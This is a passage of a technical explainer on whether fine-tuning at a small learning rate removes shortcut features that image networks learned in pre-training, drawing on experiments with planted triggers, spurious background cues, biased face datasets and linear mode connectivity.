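# Can fine-tuning with a small learning rate remove shortcuts learned during pre-training?

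## What do "shortcut", "fine-tuning" and "small learning rate" mean?

A shortcut is a rule learned by a neural network that works on its training data but fails outside it. Many networks are first pre-trained on a large general dataset, then fine-tuned. Fine-tuning is a shorter period of training that updates the same weights using a smaller dataset for a specific task. Whether a shortcut learned in pre-training survives fine-tuning depends partly on the fine-tuning data and partly on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Fine-tuning usually uses a small learning rate, and it is an open question how far this kind of training can undo shortcuts from pre-training.

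### Shortcuts

Suppose a classifier is trained to distinguish ptarmigans from prairie-chickens, two ground birds that look much alike. In the training photographs, every ptarmigan stands on snow and every prairie-chicken stands in grass, so the classifier can label them all correctly using either the bird or the background. If it relies on the background, it will label a ptarmigan in summer grass as a prairie-chicken. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) sets up this kind of task with natural photographs, giving each animal a single background in training and swapping the pairings in most of the test set.

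In this example, the background is the cue, the input attribute that the shortcut relies on. The bird's shape and plumage are the core feature, which determines the right answer regardless of the background.

The general idea of a shortcut comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They describe a shortcut as a decision rule that fits the training data and works on new data from the same source, but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set. The intended rule works on all three.

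This explains why shortcuts are easy to miss. Developers usually test a network on data randomly held back from training, where the ptarmigans stand on snow too. Geirhos and colleagues show the problem with a toy task of telling stars from moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) could each have separated the two, so nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the intended rule. A small network learned position. It did very well on held-back pictures but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere.

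Networks also learn shortcuts outside the laboratory. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions largely on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

### Why networks learn them

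Training lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. A cue that easily separates the classes lowers the loss early, before the network has learned anything harder. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studies this preference for simple cues, called simplicity bias. It defines a feature's simplicity exactly, as the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes as well as the feature allows. For example, colour needs only a simple boundary to tell white swans from most bears, though it fails on polar bears, while shape needs a more complicated boundary.

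In one of their datasets, each image stacked a handwritten digit on a photograph, always a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Either half was enough to predict the label, but the networks used only the digit, the simpler feature. On some synthetic data, networks preferred the simple feature even when it predicted the label less well than the complex ones did, which lowered their accuracy on ordinary test data as well.

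There is now a proof for one case. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-layer network whose inputs are lists of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The correct label is

y = −x₁x₂

which is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they match. This is the "exclusive or" (XOR) function. Neither number says anything about the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The third number, x₃, is the cue. It equals the label in a share 1 − λ of the inputs and is its opposite in the remaining share λ. The other numbers are noise.

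The network trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, which uses a random batch of examples at each step to estimate how to change the weights. The theorem covers the case where exceptions are very rare (λ far below 1/log *d*). As *d* grows, accuracy tends to 100% on inputs where the cue agrees with the label and to 0% where it disagrees. This happens even when there is enough data for the network to have learned the XOR rule if the cue had been absent.

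Early on, the part of each neuron's weights that responds to the cue and the part that responds to the XOR rule both grow roughly geometrically, but the cue part starts about √*d* times larger. Later, the cue is enough for the network to answer nearly all examples correctly and confidently. Those examples then contribute almost nothing to further updates, so the XOR part almost stops growing.

It is uncertain how much this applies to large networks, because the theorem concerns a small network that starts from random weights and is trained with an almost perfect cue. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations with weaker cues, the network learned the XOR rule once exceptions were common enough, but it also kept the cue. Some neurons carried the rule and others carried the cue.

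### The learning rate in fine-tuning

Each training step changes the weights by a simple formula:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Each step of gradient descent updates the weights by w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is the learning rate and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L(w) has one entry per weight, which measures how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, so subtracting the gradient moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss. If the entry for some weight is 0.5, a learning rate of 0.1 moves that weight by 0.05, and a rate of 0.001 moves it by 0.0005. At the lower rate, the weight would take a hundred steps to move as far, assuming the gradient stayed the same. The total distance therefore depends on the number of steps and the size of the gradients as well as on the learning rate.

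Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, define fine-tuning as continued training on a smaller dataset, at a learning rate often 10 to 1,000 times lower than the average rate of pre-training. Practitioners lower the rate because large steps can destroy useful things the network has already learned, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, a guide to building language models, gives this reason for cutting the rate by a factor of ten or more. Its team got the best overall results at rates of 0.000003 and 0.00001, and scores on one mathematics benchmark dropped sharply above 0.00001.

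Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found that a smaller learning rate substantially reduces the damage that specialised fine-tuning does to a language model's general abilities. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tested whether this happens only because the model learns less from fine-tuning. They compared runs at the same fine-tuning loss, using four language models of about a billion weights each, and found that lower rates still preserved more of the original abilities and changed the models' internal features less.

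However, a shortcut from pre-training is also part of what the network already contains, and the formula has no setting that separates it from features worth keeping.

Studies use "small" differently, so a report that "ordinary fine-tuning" removed something, or failed to, means little unless we know the fine-tuning rate relative to the pre-training rate. Jain and colleagues used a tenth and a hundredth of the average pre-training rate. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) called 0.01 medium and 0.001 small, after a pre-training run that began at 0.1. That run cut its rate tenfold twice, so it finished at 0.001, the same rate at which the "small" fine-tuning began. *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (Sha, He and colleagues, 2022) ran what it calls conventional fine-tuning at the full pre-training rate, which is relatively higher than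 anything Jain and colleagues tried. It compared this with a schedule that repeatedly raises the rate to a large value and lowers it again.

The raw learning rates aren't comparable either. Lubana and colleagues used plain SGD with momentum, whereas language-model training commonly uses AdamW, which rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. A rate of 0.001 is low in the first setting but would be hundreds of times too high for the model in the Hugging Face guide. Here, "small" means well below the rate used to pre-train the same network, often by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

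### What it means to remove a shortcut

People who say that fine-tuning removed a shortcut may have any of three things in mind.

In the weakest sense, removing a shortcut means only that the behaviour stops, which is all that matters to many users. The classifier now correctly labels the ptarmigan in summer grass, for example.

In a stricter sense, a shortcut is removed only when the network no longer represents the cue internally or uses it to reach an answer. Jain and colleagues test for this by training a probe, a simple classifier, to recover the cue from the network's internal activity. They also prune the network, deleting a few neurons to see whether the old behaviour comes back. The two methods can give different results because a network can represent a cue without using it. For example, a good bird classifier may well represent the snow in a picture, which is a problem only if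 it uses the snow to identify the species.

The third meaning is that the shortcut does not return quickly under further training. To test this, researchers train the repaired network on data where the shortcut works again and count the steps until it reappears. Jain and colleagues call their version reverse fine-tuning. The count needs a baseline because any network learns a simple cue quickly, even one that never relied on it.

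A shortcut can stop affecting a network's output and still be easy to relearn, so it may count as removed in one sense but not another. Sha and colleagues studied planted triggers, which are artificial marks that an attacker adds to training images so that the network assigns any image with the mark to a class of the attacker's choosing. The attack success rate is the share of marked test images assigned to that class. For one trigger, fine-tuning cut this rate from 95.4% to 7.3%, which most people would call removal. Renewed training on data with the trigger then restored it to 93.5% within two epochs (passes through the data). A clean network that had never been trained on the trigger needed seven epochs to reach a similar level, so the fine-tuned network was evidently still primed for the behaviour.

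### The counterfactual test

Comparing accuracy on two sets of photographs may not show whether the behaviour has stopped, because the sets can differ in more than their backgrounds. CounterAnimal, a collection covering 45 kinds of animal, has one set showing them in their usual habitat and another showing them against unusual backgrounds. *SwordBench* (2026) notes that CLIP models, a family of networks that match images with text, do markedly worse on the second set, which CounterAnimal's creators took as a sign that the models rely partly on the background. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) masks out the backgrounds and finds that a gap remains, so the background cannot account for all of it. Animals photographed in odd places may also be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as their pose or distance from the camera.

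A counterfactual test avoids this by changing one thing at a time in the same image. Lubana and colleagues use four versions of each test set: with the cue, without it, with the cue randomised, and with the cue intact but the rest of the image randomised. Two idealised networks would respond to these versions of the bird images as follows.

| Test photograph | Network that uses the bird | Network that uses the background |
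|---|---|---|
| Ptarmigan on snow | Ptarmigan | Ptarmigan |
| Ptarmigan with the background blanked out | Ptarmigan | Unreliable |
| Ptarmigan on a random background | Ptarmigan | Depends on the background |
| Random bird on snow | Depends on the bird | Ptarmigan |

The formal criterion is invariance to the cue, which means that the network's average loss over all the cue's possible values equals its loss on the original images. Real networks often fall between the two columns, and the size of the change in accuracy measures how much they rely on the cue.

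Lubana and colleagues also give an example of a network that does not use the shortcut. Their cue was a small box whose position in the image depended on the class. They trained a network from random weights on 2,500 images without boxes, in ten classes. Its accuracy was low, but the box barely affected it: 47.5% on images without the box, 47.4% on images with the box in the position for their class, and 47.5% with the box in random positions. When they randomised the underlying image and kept the box, accuracy fell to 9.7%, about what guessing would give.

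The last row of the table matters because a network that has learned both rules, as in the XOR simulations, can do well on photographs without the cue and still follow the cue whenever one is present. Accuracy on cue-free images alone would not reveal this. Upadhyay, Algasov and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFactual Retrieval for Evidence-Aware Individual Animal Identification*, apply the same reasoning to systems that recognise individual animals. They score each system on the full photograph, on the animal alone, and on the photograph with the animal removed, which leaves either the background or a bare silhouette.

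Such edits to natural photographs always change more than the cue. Cutting out an animal leaves edges, and the network may rarely have seen a blank grey background. Much of the evidence on fine-tuning therefore comes from coloured boxes and planted triggers, which researchers can change without altering any other pixel.

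## Does the fine-tuning data give the network a reason to drop the shortcut?

Suppose a pre-trained network relies on snow to recognise ptarmigans, and a developer fine-tunes it on new photographs. If every new photograph shows a bird against a plain studio backdrop, the network's response to snow never affects its answers, so it never causes an error. If the ptarmigans still stand on snow and the prairie-chickens in grass, the shortcut keeps producing correct answers. But if the photographs include a prairie-chicken on snow, a network that follows the background gets it wrong, and training then moves the weights away from the shortcut.

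The studio pictures are cue-free data, and the prairie-chicken on snow is a counterexample. These two kinds of data have very different effects, though both are easily called "unbiased". Which kind the fine-tuning set contains can determine whether the network drops the shortcut, regardless of the learning rate.

### A model with two weights

A model small enough to work through by hand shows this exactly. Its output is

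f = a × core + b × cue

The core input is always +1 or −1 and always equals the label y. Both weights start at 0.5, as if pre-training had taught the model to rely equally on the core feature and the cue. The loss is half the squared error, ½(f − y)², so the gradient for each weight is the error times that weight's input. With learning rate η, the updates are

a ← a − η(f − y) × core

b ← b − η(f − y) × cue

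If the cue is absent from the fine-tuning data, its input is 0, so the update to b is also 0. The core weight a rises to 1, while b stays at 0.5 regardless of the learning rate or number of steps. The model then answers cue-free test data perfectly, so fine-tuning appears to have worked, but a cue that returns and contradicts the label still halves the output. If b had started at 1.5, that cue would reverse the answer.

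If the cue still matches the label, then f = 0.5y + 0.5y = y. The error is zero, so both gradients are zero and the weights don't change. If the weights instead started at 0.2 and 0.6, fine-tuning would remove the remaining error by raising both equally, to 0.3 and 0.7, which would strengthen the shortcut.

Now let the cue be +1 or −1 at random. The gradient for b is

(f − y) × cue = (a − 1) × y × cue + b

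The first term averages to zero because the cue is no longer related to the label, which leaves only b. On average, each step therefore multiplies the cue weight by (1 − η). The weight halves in about 693 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and about 7 steps at 0.1.

In real datasets, the cue often predicts the label better than chance but not perfectly. If it points to the wrong label in a share p of the examples, each step from this starting point multiplies the average cue weight by (1 − 2pη).

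| Fine-tuning data | Steps to halve the cue weight at rate 0.001 | Steps at rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cue absent | Never | Never |
| Cue always matches the label | Never | Never |
| Cue matches the label in 95% of examples | 6,931 | 69 |
| Cue random | 693 | 7 |

The learning rate matters only if the fine-tuning data contains counterexamples to the shortcut. In that case, halving the share of counterexamples slows the shortcut's removal about as much as halving the learning rate.

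Many training recipes also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, regardless of the data. The cue weight therefore shrinks too, but very slowly. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay strength of 0.0005, halving it would take about 1.4 million steps.

### Why updates stay within the fine-tuning data

The cue-absent case holds for any linear classifier, as Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) explain in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* An image enters such a classifier as a list of numbers x, which the classifier combines with a list of weights w. With the standard logistic loss and labels of 0 or 1, the gradient for one image is

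∇ℓ = (σ(w·x) − y) x

where σ(w·x) is the classifier's estimated probability that the label is 1. The part in brackets is a single number, so each update just adds some multiple of an image to the weights. However long training runs, the total change is a weighted sum of the fine-tuning images. The set of all such sums is called the span of the images.

Suppose a cue is a direction v in input space that is orthogonal to every fine-tuning image x, so that v·x = 0. The classifier's response to the cue is w·v, and adding multiples of these images to w cannot change it. Such directions always exist when the dataset has fewer images than each image has numbers. This is usually the case, since a 224×224 colour picture contains 150,528 numbers.

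Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove where this kind of training ends up. If the loss has a minimum and the learning rate is suitable, gradient descent converges to

final weights = w* + (the part of the initial weights orthogonal to the fine-tuning data)

Here w* depends only on the fine-tuning data. The learning rate does not appear in the formula, so it affects how fast the model converges but not which solution it reaches. Counterexamples bring the cue into the span, where the initial weights have no lasting influence. In this linear setting, a shortcut learned solely in pre-training can therefore outlast counterexamples only if training stops too early.

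A similar rule holds for each layer of a deep network. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, show that a layer's gradient is an error signal multiplied by the layer's input, so its updates stay in the span of the inputs that reach it. *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers* (2021) shows that in deep linear networks, the part of the first layer orthogonal to the target data stays exactly the same during fine-tuning.

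In practical networks, though, a shortcut can survive cue-free data but won't necessarily do so. Deeper layers receive processed features instead of pixels, and a yellow square may produce some of the same features as a yellow flower, so training on flowers could change the response to the square. AdamW's rescaling can also move the updates outside the span.

Fine-tuning data can also introduce a new shortcut. In *LEVI*, Roh, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a network that already uses backgrounds to recognise ducks. If most ducks in the fine-tuning pictures are white, the network may learn to use colour as well and end up with two shortcuts. They observed a related pattern in a language model fine-tuned to recommend films and products. When the test data differed from the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned model did worse than both the pre-trained model and one trained from scratch.

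### Shortcuts that survive cue-free data

Salman and colleagues tested the prediction on real networks, starting with a planted trigger. They added a yellow square to some of the pictures in the 118 dog classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. They pre-trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on the altered collection, then fine-tuned it on other image datasets in which the square never appeared.

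Their attack success rate is the share of correctly classified test images that the network gets wrong once the square is added. Any wrong answer counts, whereas Sha and colleagues counted only images assigned to the attacker's chosen class. A square can also cause mistakes by hiding part of the picture, so it is useful to compare the rate with that of a network pre-trained on unaltered ImageNet.

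The network with the planted trigger was more sensitive to the square across the target datasets. The effect was clearest when Salman and colleagues froze every layer except the last, and smaller but still present when they updated the whole network. Marking more dog pictures with the square made the pre-trained network more sensitive to it, but after fine-tuning there was no clear relationship between sensitivity and the share of pictures marked. Even a small share was enough for the trigger to carry over.

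This result seems to carry over only partly to other network designs. When they repeated the experiment with other designs and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the trigger again survived last-layer training. Under full fine-tuning, though, all of these designs seemed more robust to the trigger than ResNet-18. Fine-tuning on cue-free data may therefore weaken a trigger considerably in some networks, even though nothing in the data contradicts it.

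They next tested a more natural cue, the presence of people. They used MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, to build a training set in which people appeared with dogs but never with cats. The resulting network was more likely to answer "dog" when a person was in the picture. They then fine-tuned it on 485 new pictures of cats and 485 of dogs, none containing people. The network remained highly sensitive to people, whether fine-tuning updated only the last layer or every layer. The learning rate was 0.005, half the 0.01 used in pre-training. A small fine-tuning rate is usually a tenth or a hundredth of the pre-training rate, so too small a learning rate is unlikely to explain this failure.

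Their third experiment used CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, to train a network to tell old faces from young ones. The pre-training set had 4,000 old men and 1,000 young men, with the numbers reversed for women, so the network learned to associate men with old age. Salman and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 5,000 young and 5,000 old women. It still tended to label men as old, again under both kinds of fine-tuning.

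Cohen-Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned on women only. Their task was to separate blond from non-blond hair in CelebA, where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men are blond. They used 64 pictures, half of them originals and half the same pictures with the hair colour edited to the opposite class. A CLIP model fine-tuned on this set was more robust than one fine-tuned on all of CelebA, measured by accuracy on the combination of sex and hair colour that each model classified least accurately.

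The two results are consistent if fine-tuning on data without the cue mostly preserves a network's existing response to it. The CLIP model seems to have handled men's hair reasonably well before and after fine-tuning, while the age classifier misjudged men both times.

Nobody has to plant these cues. A standard ImageNet network associates a chain-like pattern with its "chainlink fence" class and a yellow circle with "tennis ball". Salman and colleagues fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10, which has neither class, then laid the patterns over CIFAR-10 test images. The network's predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes. Those of a network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch did not, so the sensitivity must have come from pre-training. Salman and colleagues found the same for other target datasets, including ones of birds, aircraft and food.

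### When the cue still predicts the label

A developer who fine-tunes on data from the same kind of source as the pre-training data may keep the cue without noticing. The underlying problem, according to *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), is that gradient updates cannot separate the part of the training signal that makes a task learnable from the part that only correlates with it.

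In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet network to detect an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They selected the images so that every diseased case had been X-rayed from front to back and every healthy case from back to front. The network reached 98.2% accuracy on test images that kept this pairing and 39.6% on images that reversed it. The learning rate was only 0.0001, so a low rate did not stop the network from learning to use the direction of the X-ray as a cue.

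Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, studied a cue that a network already responded to before fine-tuning. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and its attention heads determine how much each patch affects later calculations. They found that one head in a transformer pre-trained on ordinary photographs focused on the text that hospitals print in the corner of X-rays. In 123 of 200 X-rays, the head gave the top-left corner more than twice the average attention it gave the central lung area. When they digitally painted over the text, attention to the lungs rose in those X-rays but not in the others.

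They then fine-tuned all 12 layers for 15 epochs at a base learning rate of 0.00002. Of the 123 affected cases, 121 remained affected. The average ratio of corner to lung attention fell from 35.6 to 29.2, and the overall share of affected pictures rose slightly, from 61.5% to 62.5%. Updating only the last two layers left 122 of the 123 cases affected.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi attribute this to the data. The printed text identifies the hospital, as the metal token did for the pneumonia network, so it still helps predict the diagnosis and the loss never penalises attention to it. This is plausible, but they did not test it. A test would require fine-tuning on the same X-rays without the text, which they leave to future work. They also used only 200 images and a very low learning rate, lower still in the earlier layers, so the same result could have come from the weights changing too little.

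It is also unclear how much the head affects a diagnosis. When they disabled it in a network that already classified chest X-rays, 5% of predictions changed, with no meaningful difference between affected and unaffected pictures. Disabling three suspect heads changed 10%, again with no meaningful difference. They conclude that other components carry the same information, but the network may instead attend to the text without using it much. The 121 cases therefore show that a pattern of attention survived, but not that the network's answers still depend on a shortcut.

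### What counterexamples can remove

To test whether contradicting evidence works better, Salman and colleagues used the yellow square again, this time placing it at random across all classes of the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning the whole network on this data removed the square's effect, but training only the last layer left part of it. The frozen layers may have mixed the square with useful features in a way the last layer could not undo, though retraining the last layer alone does fix some other shortcuts.

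The same planted trigger survived full fine-tuning on cue-free data but disappeared after full fine-tuning on counterexamples. Of these experiments, this comparison is the clearest evidence that whether fine-tuning removes a shortcut can depend on the fine-tuning data.

The age classifier's shortcut was harder to remove. Salman and colleagues also fine-tuned this network on balanced sets that included men. In one set, the young and old groups each had 4,000 women and 1,000 men; in another, each had 2,500 women and 2,500 men, so sex did not predict age in either set. Yet even when they updated every layer, the network remained more sensitive to sex than one pre-trained on balanced data. The learning rate of 0.05 was not especially low, but 20 epochs at their batch size is only about 200 updates, which may have been too few. The network may also have memorized the 10,000 pictures individually.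 Its errors, and therefore its gradients, would then have shrunk while it still relied partly on sex.

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They pre-trained one ResNet-50 to tell men from women, which should make it especially prone to using sex as a cue, and others to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned each network on 1,024 CelebA pictures for 11 attributes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false-positive rate, the share of people without an attribute whom the network labels as having it.

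The network pre-trained on sex was more biased than the others for 4 of the 11 attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes) and no more biased for the other 7. The shortcut was more likely to carry over if it still correlated with the label, the attribute was harder to see than the person's sex, or there were few fine-tuning pictures. With enough pictures, about 512 for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes, the networks became equally biased whatever their pre-training.

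But more data did not always help. In a version of MS-COCO where the objects in a picture strongly predicted a person's sex, going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures widened the gap between the networks. Wang and Russakovsky suggest that the correlation was so strong that the shortcut remained useful. The two-weight model predicts this when counterexamples are rare.

They then asked how much a developer would need to change the data. In their task on bags under the eyes, 20% of the people with bags were women. They fine-tuned MoCo, a network pre-trained without labels, and measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking). They changed the fine-tuning set in two ways, by swapping in new pictures and by giving more weight to pictures already there.

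| Share of women among people with bags under the eyes | AUC, new pictures | False-positive gap, new pictures | AUC, reweighting | False-positive gap, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (original) | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

A shift of ten percentage points removed about 40% of the gap without reducing performance, and a shift of twenty removed nearly all of it but reduced performance slightly. For chairs in MS-COCO, moving from 20% to 40% narrowed the gap from −0.024 to −0.002 while the AUC stayed at 0.84. Fine-tuning sets of only 128 pictures required larger changes. Reweighting was less effective but required no new pictures.

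These runs are strong evidence that modest changes to fine-tuning data can control the final network's bias. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning erases a shortcut learned in pre-training, because the original fine-tuning set also contained the correlation and could have caused much of the gap. The experiments with the network pre-trained on sex test this more directly.

Wang and Russakovsky attribute their disagreement with Salman and colleagues to frozen layers. That explains the yellow square result but not the age classifier, which stayed biased after fine-tuning on balanced data even though every layer could change. Salman and colleagues also tested whether any trace of the earlier bias was left, while Wang and Russakovsky tested how far the bias could be reduced, and a large reduction can still leave a trace.

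In medical imaging, *SWiFT* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a whole network on rebalanced data gave inconsistent results. It concludes that reweighting alone is not enough once a network has learned a strong shortcut.

Most of these studies change several things at once, but the second experiment in *Stable but Wrong* isolates the effect of counterexamples more carefully. Zhang and colleagues trained a network normally on CIFAR-10, then continued training with a faint four-by-four-pixel mark in the corner of every automobile picture. To measure the shortcut, they added the mark to 9,000 test pictures of other things. This changed the network's answer for 33.5% of the pictures, compared with 1.2% before it was trained on marked pictures.

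They then tried to repair the network with 10, 50 or 200 selected pictures. About half were counterexamples, which were correctly labelled pictures of things other than automobiles with the mark, and the rest were automobiles without the mark. One control used the same pictures and labels but left out the mark, and another used random pictures. Each repair ran for five epochs and replayed 5,000 ordinary training pictures in every epoch. The table shows how far sensitivity fell from its starting value of 0.335.

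| Selected pictures | With counterexamples | Same pictures, no mark | Random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| 50 | 0.234 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| 200 | 0.277 | 0.078 | 0.081 |

With 50 pictures, about 25 of them marked, sensitivity fell to about 0.101. Accuracy on automobiles, which the shortcut had lowered, rose from 48.3% to 80.5%. The matched control reduced sensitivity by only 0.087, so most of the improvement came from the contradiction between mark and label, not from the extra training.

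The controls also show where the two-weight model is too simple. Training without the mark removed about a quarter of the sensitivity, whereas the model predicts no change. But using 200 unmarked pictures instead of 10 didn't help further, while adding counterexamples kept helping.

Even the largest set of counterexamples left the network several times more sensitive to the mark than it had been originally. This was a fairly easy case, because the network had learned the classes properly before the mark appeared in its training data, so it had sound features it could use instead, and because Zhang and colleagues knew exactly which cue to contradict. All the repairs used a learning rate of 0.0003, about a third of the rate at which the network had learned the shortcut, so the experiment cannot show whether a higher rate would have removed the remaining sensitivity.

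## What happens to a shortcut when only the learning rate changes?

Researchers isolate the effect of the learning rate by repeating the fine-tuning at several rates with the same network and data. In the two-weight model, a higher rate removes the shortcut sooner if the data contain counterexamples, but makes no difference if the data don't contain the cue.

Deep networks behave differently from the model when the fine-tuning data lacks the cue. In several experiments, a high enough learning rate removed a shortcut even though nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicted it, usually with some loss of accuracy. Lower rates often left the shortcut in place. Most of this evidence dates from 2022 and 2023 and comes from image networks that are small by today's standards, but a 2026 experiment on a different kind of model found a similar trade-off.

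### One network at several rates

Lubana and colleagues ran the most direct test, using their small box whose position reveals the class. They pre-trained a ResNet-18 on 47,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, with boxes on 60% to 90% of them depending on the run. They then fine-tuned it on the remaining 2,500 pictures, which had no boxes.

They then ran the counterfactual test with its four versions of the test pictures. When the box is in a random place, a network that always follows it is right about 10% of the time, by chance. When a random picture is behind the box, an answer counts as correct if it matches the box, so a network that ignores the box scores about 10% and one that always follows it scores 100%.

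The table shows accuracy (%) after fine-tuning at a small rate, 0.001, and a medium rate, 0.01.

| Pre-training pictures with a box | Fine-tuning rate | No box | Box in the right place | Box in a random place | Random picture, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.001 | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| 60% | 0.01 | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| 90% | 0.001 | 64.7 | 97.9 | 15.3 | 90.7 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 67.2 | 95.4 | 49.6 | 46.6 |

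The first network still relied on the box after fine-tuning. A randomly placed box cut its accuracy from 75.8% to 17.5%, and when the box and the picture pointed to different answers, its answer nearly always matched the box. We would expect both results from a network that follows the box in about 89% of pictures and uses the object in the rest. Such a network would score about 17% with randomly placed boxes and 90% with random pictures. A developer who tested the first network only on pictures without boxes would see the 75.8% and might think that fine-tuning had worked.

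The medium rate made little difference when 60% of the pre-training pictures had boxes, but when 90% did, it roughly halved the last column, from 90.7% to 46.6%. In between, the medium rate gave 78.6% at a box share of 70% and 63.6% at 80%. At the small rate, the figure stayed between 90% and 91% for every box share.

The network that had seen the most boxes lost more of its reliance on them, possibly because it had learned less about the objects themselves. It would then have made more mistakes on the box-free pictures, and more mistakes produce larger gradients, which move the weights further at the same learning rate.

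The benefit of the medium rate was less clear with other cues. In a version of CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, the colour and position of the box together gave the label. With boxes on 60% to 80% of the pre-training pictures, the networks' answers matched the box in 94% to 97% of random pictures after fine-tuning at the small rate, and in 85% to 91% at the medium rate. With boxes on 90%, the small rate gave the lower figure, 30.9% compared with 57.9% at the medium rate. In a third dataset, where the cue was a picture of clothing attached to each photograph, 62% to 68% of answers matched the cue at the small rate and 56% to 61% at the medium rate. Raising a small rate tenfold therefore often weakened the shortcut but did not reliably remove it.

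A large learning rate did make the networks ignore the box, but with only 2,500 pictures to learn from, they then did poorly on ordinary pictures. Lubana and colleagues therefore left these results out of their comparison. They attribute the poor accuracy to large steps, which they say make fine-tuning much like training from scratch. Training from scratch on the same 2,500 pictures reached only 47.5% accuracy, compared with 75.8% for the network fine-tuned at the small rate.

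A second experiment makes it less likely that the small rate failed only because 2,500 pictures provide few updates. Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 and the older VGG-13 on all of CIFAR-10, without boxes, for 100 epochs, or about 20,000 updates. Networks fine-tuned at a small or medium rate still responded to boxes much as they had before, while those fine-tuned at a large rate ignored them.

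### The straight line between old and new weights

Lubana and colleagues connected these results to a property called linear mode connectivity. Suppose w₁ is the list of pre-trained weights and w₂ the list of fine-tuned weights. They can be mixed in any proportion:

w(t) = (1 − t)w₁ + t w₂

As t goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from the old network to the new one. Every mixture is a working network with its own loss. The two networks are linearly connected if the loss along the way never rises above the weighted average of the losses at the ends:

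L(w(t)) ≤ (1 − t)L(w₁) + t L(w₂) for every t from 0 to 1

If two networks each have a loss of 0.1 but a network with the average of their weights has a loss of 2, there is a barrier between them. Before looking for barriers, researchers have to line up the neurons of the two networks. Swapping two neurons within a layer, along with their connections, changes the order of the weights but not what the network computes, so two networks that compute the same thing could otherwise seem to have a barrier between them.

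After fine-tuning at a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network remained linearly connected to the pre-trained one on pictures with boxes, and the two responded similarly to the test sets. After fine-tuning at a large rate, a barrier separated the two networks, and the fine-tuned one no longer relied on the box.

The one exception was a network whose pre-training pictures all had a box in the right place. Fine-tuning it produced a barrier and changed its behaviour even at small learning rates. Lubana and colleagues explain that this network had learned to use only the box, so it had to change to do the new task at all. Fine-tuning with a small learning rate can therefore replace a shortcut when the network has learned nothing else, but then pre-training has contributed very little worth keeping.

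### What the theory supports

Lubana and colleagues conjectured that if two trained networks cannot be linearly connected, even after their neurons have been lined up, the networks must respond differently to changes in some attribute of the input. Their experiments support this, but they have not proved it for ordinary deep networks.

They do prove a related theorem for networks with one hidden layer that fit their training data perfectly. Two such networks cannot be linearly connected if they rely on features of different complexity, such as a simple box and a complicated shape. They present this as confirming the conjecture in a simple case, but the theorem is the converse of the conjecture. The conjecture is that a barrier between two networks implies a difference in their behaviour.

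The distinction matters to a developer who wants to use connectivity to test for shortcuts. If the fine-tuned network is still connected to the old one, the theorem suggests that it still relies on a feature of similar complexity, which may well be the same shortcut. If there is a barrier, the conjecture implies that the network's behaviour has changed in some way, but the change need not involve the shortcut.

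Even a connected pair can follow different rules if the model is simple enough. In the two-weight model, when the cue always matches the label, the loss is

L = ½(a + b − 1)²

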